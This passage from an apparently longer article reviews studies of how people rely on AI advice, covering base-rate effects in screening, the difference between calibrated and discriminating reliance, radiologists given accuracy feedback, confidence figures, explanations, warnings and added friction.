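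Errors therefore reduced trust in the chatbot more than trust in people, as they did with the statistical model in the forecasting studies. But participants still followed the error-prone chatbot at least as often as they followed a human, so this was not algorithm aversion in the full sense. The human advisers were also at a disadvantage, because nearly half the time they had to argue against their own answer.

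### What rare cases do to a model's reputation

Even prompt feedback can mislead when a system looks for something rare. The imaginary screening system catches 40 of the 50 ill people among 10,000, but only 9.1% of the people it flags are ill. A doctor who follows up her first ten flags has a 38% chance of finding no ill patients. She might conclude that the system is useless, although it catches 80% of the people who are ill.

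Her experience with unflagged patients would be an equally poor guide to how well the system works. There is a 90% chance that none of her first 100 unflagged patients is ill, but a program that never flagged anyone would have a 61% chance of the same record over 100 patients. To judge how well a system catches illness, she needs to see it tested on many people who are ill, and she sees very few of them in her ordinary work.

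Developers often train a model on extra examples of a rare condition, and the model may then predict that condition too often. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people respond to such a model. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, flu or dengue fever, a tropical disease that was the rarest of the three. They answered alone, saw an AI's suggestion and answered again. Each participant used one model trained on balanced data and one trained on too many dengue cases.

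People became better over time at deciding when to follow the balanced model. The model with too much dengue in its training data disrupted this learning. This may be because people find right and wrong advice harder to tell apart when most of it names the same disease, as von Felten and colleagues had proposed beforehand. The model's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates also reinforced each other, since people who overlook how rare dengue is have little reason to question a model that keeps suggesting it. The participants were lay people in an online task, and doctors who know how rare dengue is in their area might be better at resisting the model's advice.

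### Following the right amount of advice, at random

A remedy can match a person's average trust to a model's accuracy and still leave her making poor decisions. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Anna and Beth both know that it is right 80% of the time, and both follow it on 80 questions. Anna picks her 80 at random, while Beth has some ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

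| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, advice followed | 64 | 72 |
| AI right, advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| AI wrong, advice followed | 16 | 8 |
| AI wrong, advice rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 84 |

Anna's trust is perfectly calibrated, but she would get more right, 80 out of 100, if she always followed the AI. Beth holds the same belief about the AI and follows its advice just as often, yet she is more accurate than it is. Persuading Anna to follow all 100 suggestions would make her more accurate but no better at judging which ones to follow. Her accuracy would also fall with the AI's if it got worse.

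The fair test of a remedy is therefore whether people follow more of the right advice without following more of the wrong advice, or less of the wrong advice without following less of the right advice. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, remedies improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices.

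### Telling radiologists how well they and the AI did

Telling people an AI's accuracy made almost no difference in the age-guessing task, but those participants never learned their own accuracy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, told eight practising radiologists both the AI's accuracy and their own. The radiologists first looked for prostate cancer on 75 MRI scans. For each scan, they recorded a diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. At least a month later, each radiologist saw a summary of their accuracy with and without the AI in the first session, the AI's accuracy alone, and how many of their changed answers had been right or wrong. They had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 scans, 50 of them repeats from the first session, with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start.

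In the first session, the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but not as well as the AI alone, because they rejected too much of its good advice. In the second, they followed the AI more, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The summary and the earlier display of the AI's answer were introduced together, so we can't tell from this experiment which made the radiologists follow the AI more. With only eight radiologists, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

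The summary may have failed to help because it contained only totals. A radiologist who learns that the AI is more accurate than she is has a reason to follow it more often, but she can't tell from a total which of today's scans it has misread. Results for individual cases would be more useful for spotting those errors. Curl's maintainers get such results by testing each report against the code, but a radiologist may not learn for years that she missed a cancer.

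Chen and colleagues found that a majority vote of the radiologists' AI-assisted decisions could beat the AI. This does suggest that the radiologists had something to add, because if they had all been copying the AI, the vote would have reproduced its answers.

### Confidence figures

Dratsch suggested, according to RSNA, that a system could reduce automation bias by showing how confident it is in each result. The betting game shows how well this can work. Its questions were invented, so participants could judge each answer only by the AI's confidence. The best rule was to accept any answer with a confidence of at least 45% and reject the rest, which would be right about 91% of the time. Accepting every answer would have been right only 70% of the time. Participants who saw no misleading confidence figures judged about 90% of the answers correctly, so they had learned to tell good advice from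 bad almost as well as the figures allowed.

The benefit depends on the figures being informative, as the five confidently wrong answers showed, and on the person having no strong opinion of her own. In the chest X-ray and fact-checking experiments, people had their own evidence and combined it badly with the AI's probability.

### Explanations, and support that suits the task

Explanations can make a model's wrong answer more convincing, even though they should help people catch mistakes by exposing the model's reasoning. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study in which 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The AI explained its advice either by drawing a box around the abnormal area or by showing similar images from earlier patients.

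| | Box on the image | Similar earlier images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians use correct advice and made no clear difference when the advice was wrong. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, physicians with boxes were more accurate overall. But they also made up their minds about the advice faster, even when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, physicians got only about a quarter of cases right with either kind of explanation.

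Written explanations had opposite effects on two kinds of problem in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). Cohen, Feng and colleagues tested picture puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and logic questions from the US law school admission test. There were 20 people in each group, and the AI was right on six of every ten problems. The results for the logic questions were:

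| What accompanied the AI's answer | Agreed with it when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's explanation followed more of its good advice and caught more of its errors. They were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

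On the picture puzzles, people who saw the AI's written explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. These differences were not statistically significant, and the two groups got their advice from different models, so the results only hint that probabilities suit this task better. In a smaller experiment with the same type of puzzle, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident.

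An explanation may help most when the reader can check each step. A reader can test an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, but a written description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. This would also explain the result with the box on the X-ray, which shows a physician where to look but gives her no argument to test.

The chatbot experiments offer some support. When participants had confidently given a different answer from the chatbot's and got no feedback, a bare statement of its answer persuaded 25% of them if it was right and 32% if it was wrong. After a conversation, the figures were 81% and 48%. The increase was much larger when the chatbot was right, probably because these participants knew enough to test its arguments. When participants were unsure of their answers, the chatbot was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was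 right.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions would have been if the AI had decided the puzzles on which it clearly favoured one option and people who could see its probabilities had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% those people achieved when they decided every puzzle. No participants worked under this arrangement, but the fact-checking experiment found a similar advantage in letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident.

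### Warnings and added friction

The easiest remedy is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on people using chatbots and similar tools and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with its standard warning as without it. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Participants in the GPT-4.5 experiments had also read that their adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically.

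A warning of this kind applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues report better results when the chatbot cites its sources, which makes checking easier, but found that explanations without sources can lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

Other designers add friction, for instance by making people give their own answer or wait before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such measures, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, on decisions about food and found that they can reduce over-reliance. But when participants had to identify the main source of carbohydrate in a meal, those who found the work more mentally demanding did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong answers on this task, but not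 more of its right ones. These correlations between people don't prove that harder thinking makes anyone reject good advice, but they illustrate why a fall in over-reliance isn't enough to call a remedy a success. The veterinary radiologists who had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's resisted more of its errors, but also missed more of its correct findings.

Friction might do less harm if it appeared only when someone was trusting the AI too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) explores support that adapts to a user's current trust, hypothesizing that people over-rely when their trust is high and under-rely when it is low. It notes that trust as a personality trait had not predicted reliance in earlier studies. A system would therefore have to track each person's trust as it changed, instead of sorting users into trusting and sceptical types at the start.

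Efforts to change doctors' general attitude to AI have had little effect. In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they used it, and found no significant difference in their decisions. Radiologists with more experience of such tools made about as many errors as those with less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had training in AI literacy.

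More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues on three kinds of task. In these experiments, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately. Users of the model trained on too many dengue cases could be told in one sentence that it predicts dengue too often. They would then know to question that diagnosis without becoming more suspicious of its other diagnoses.
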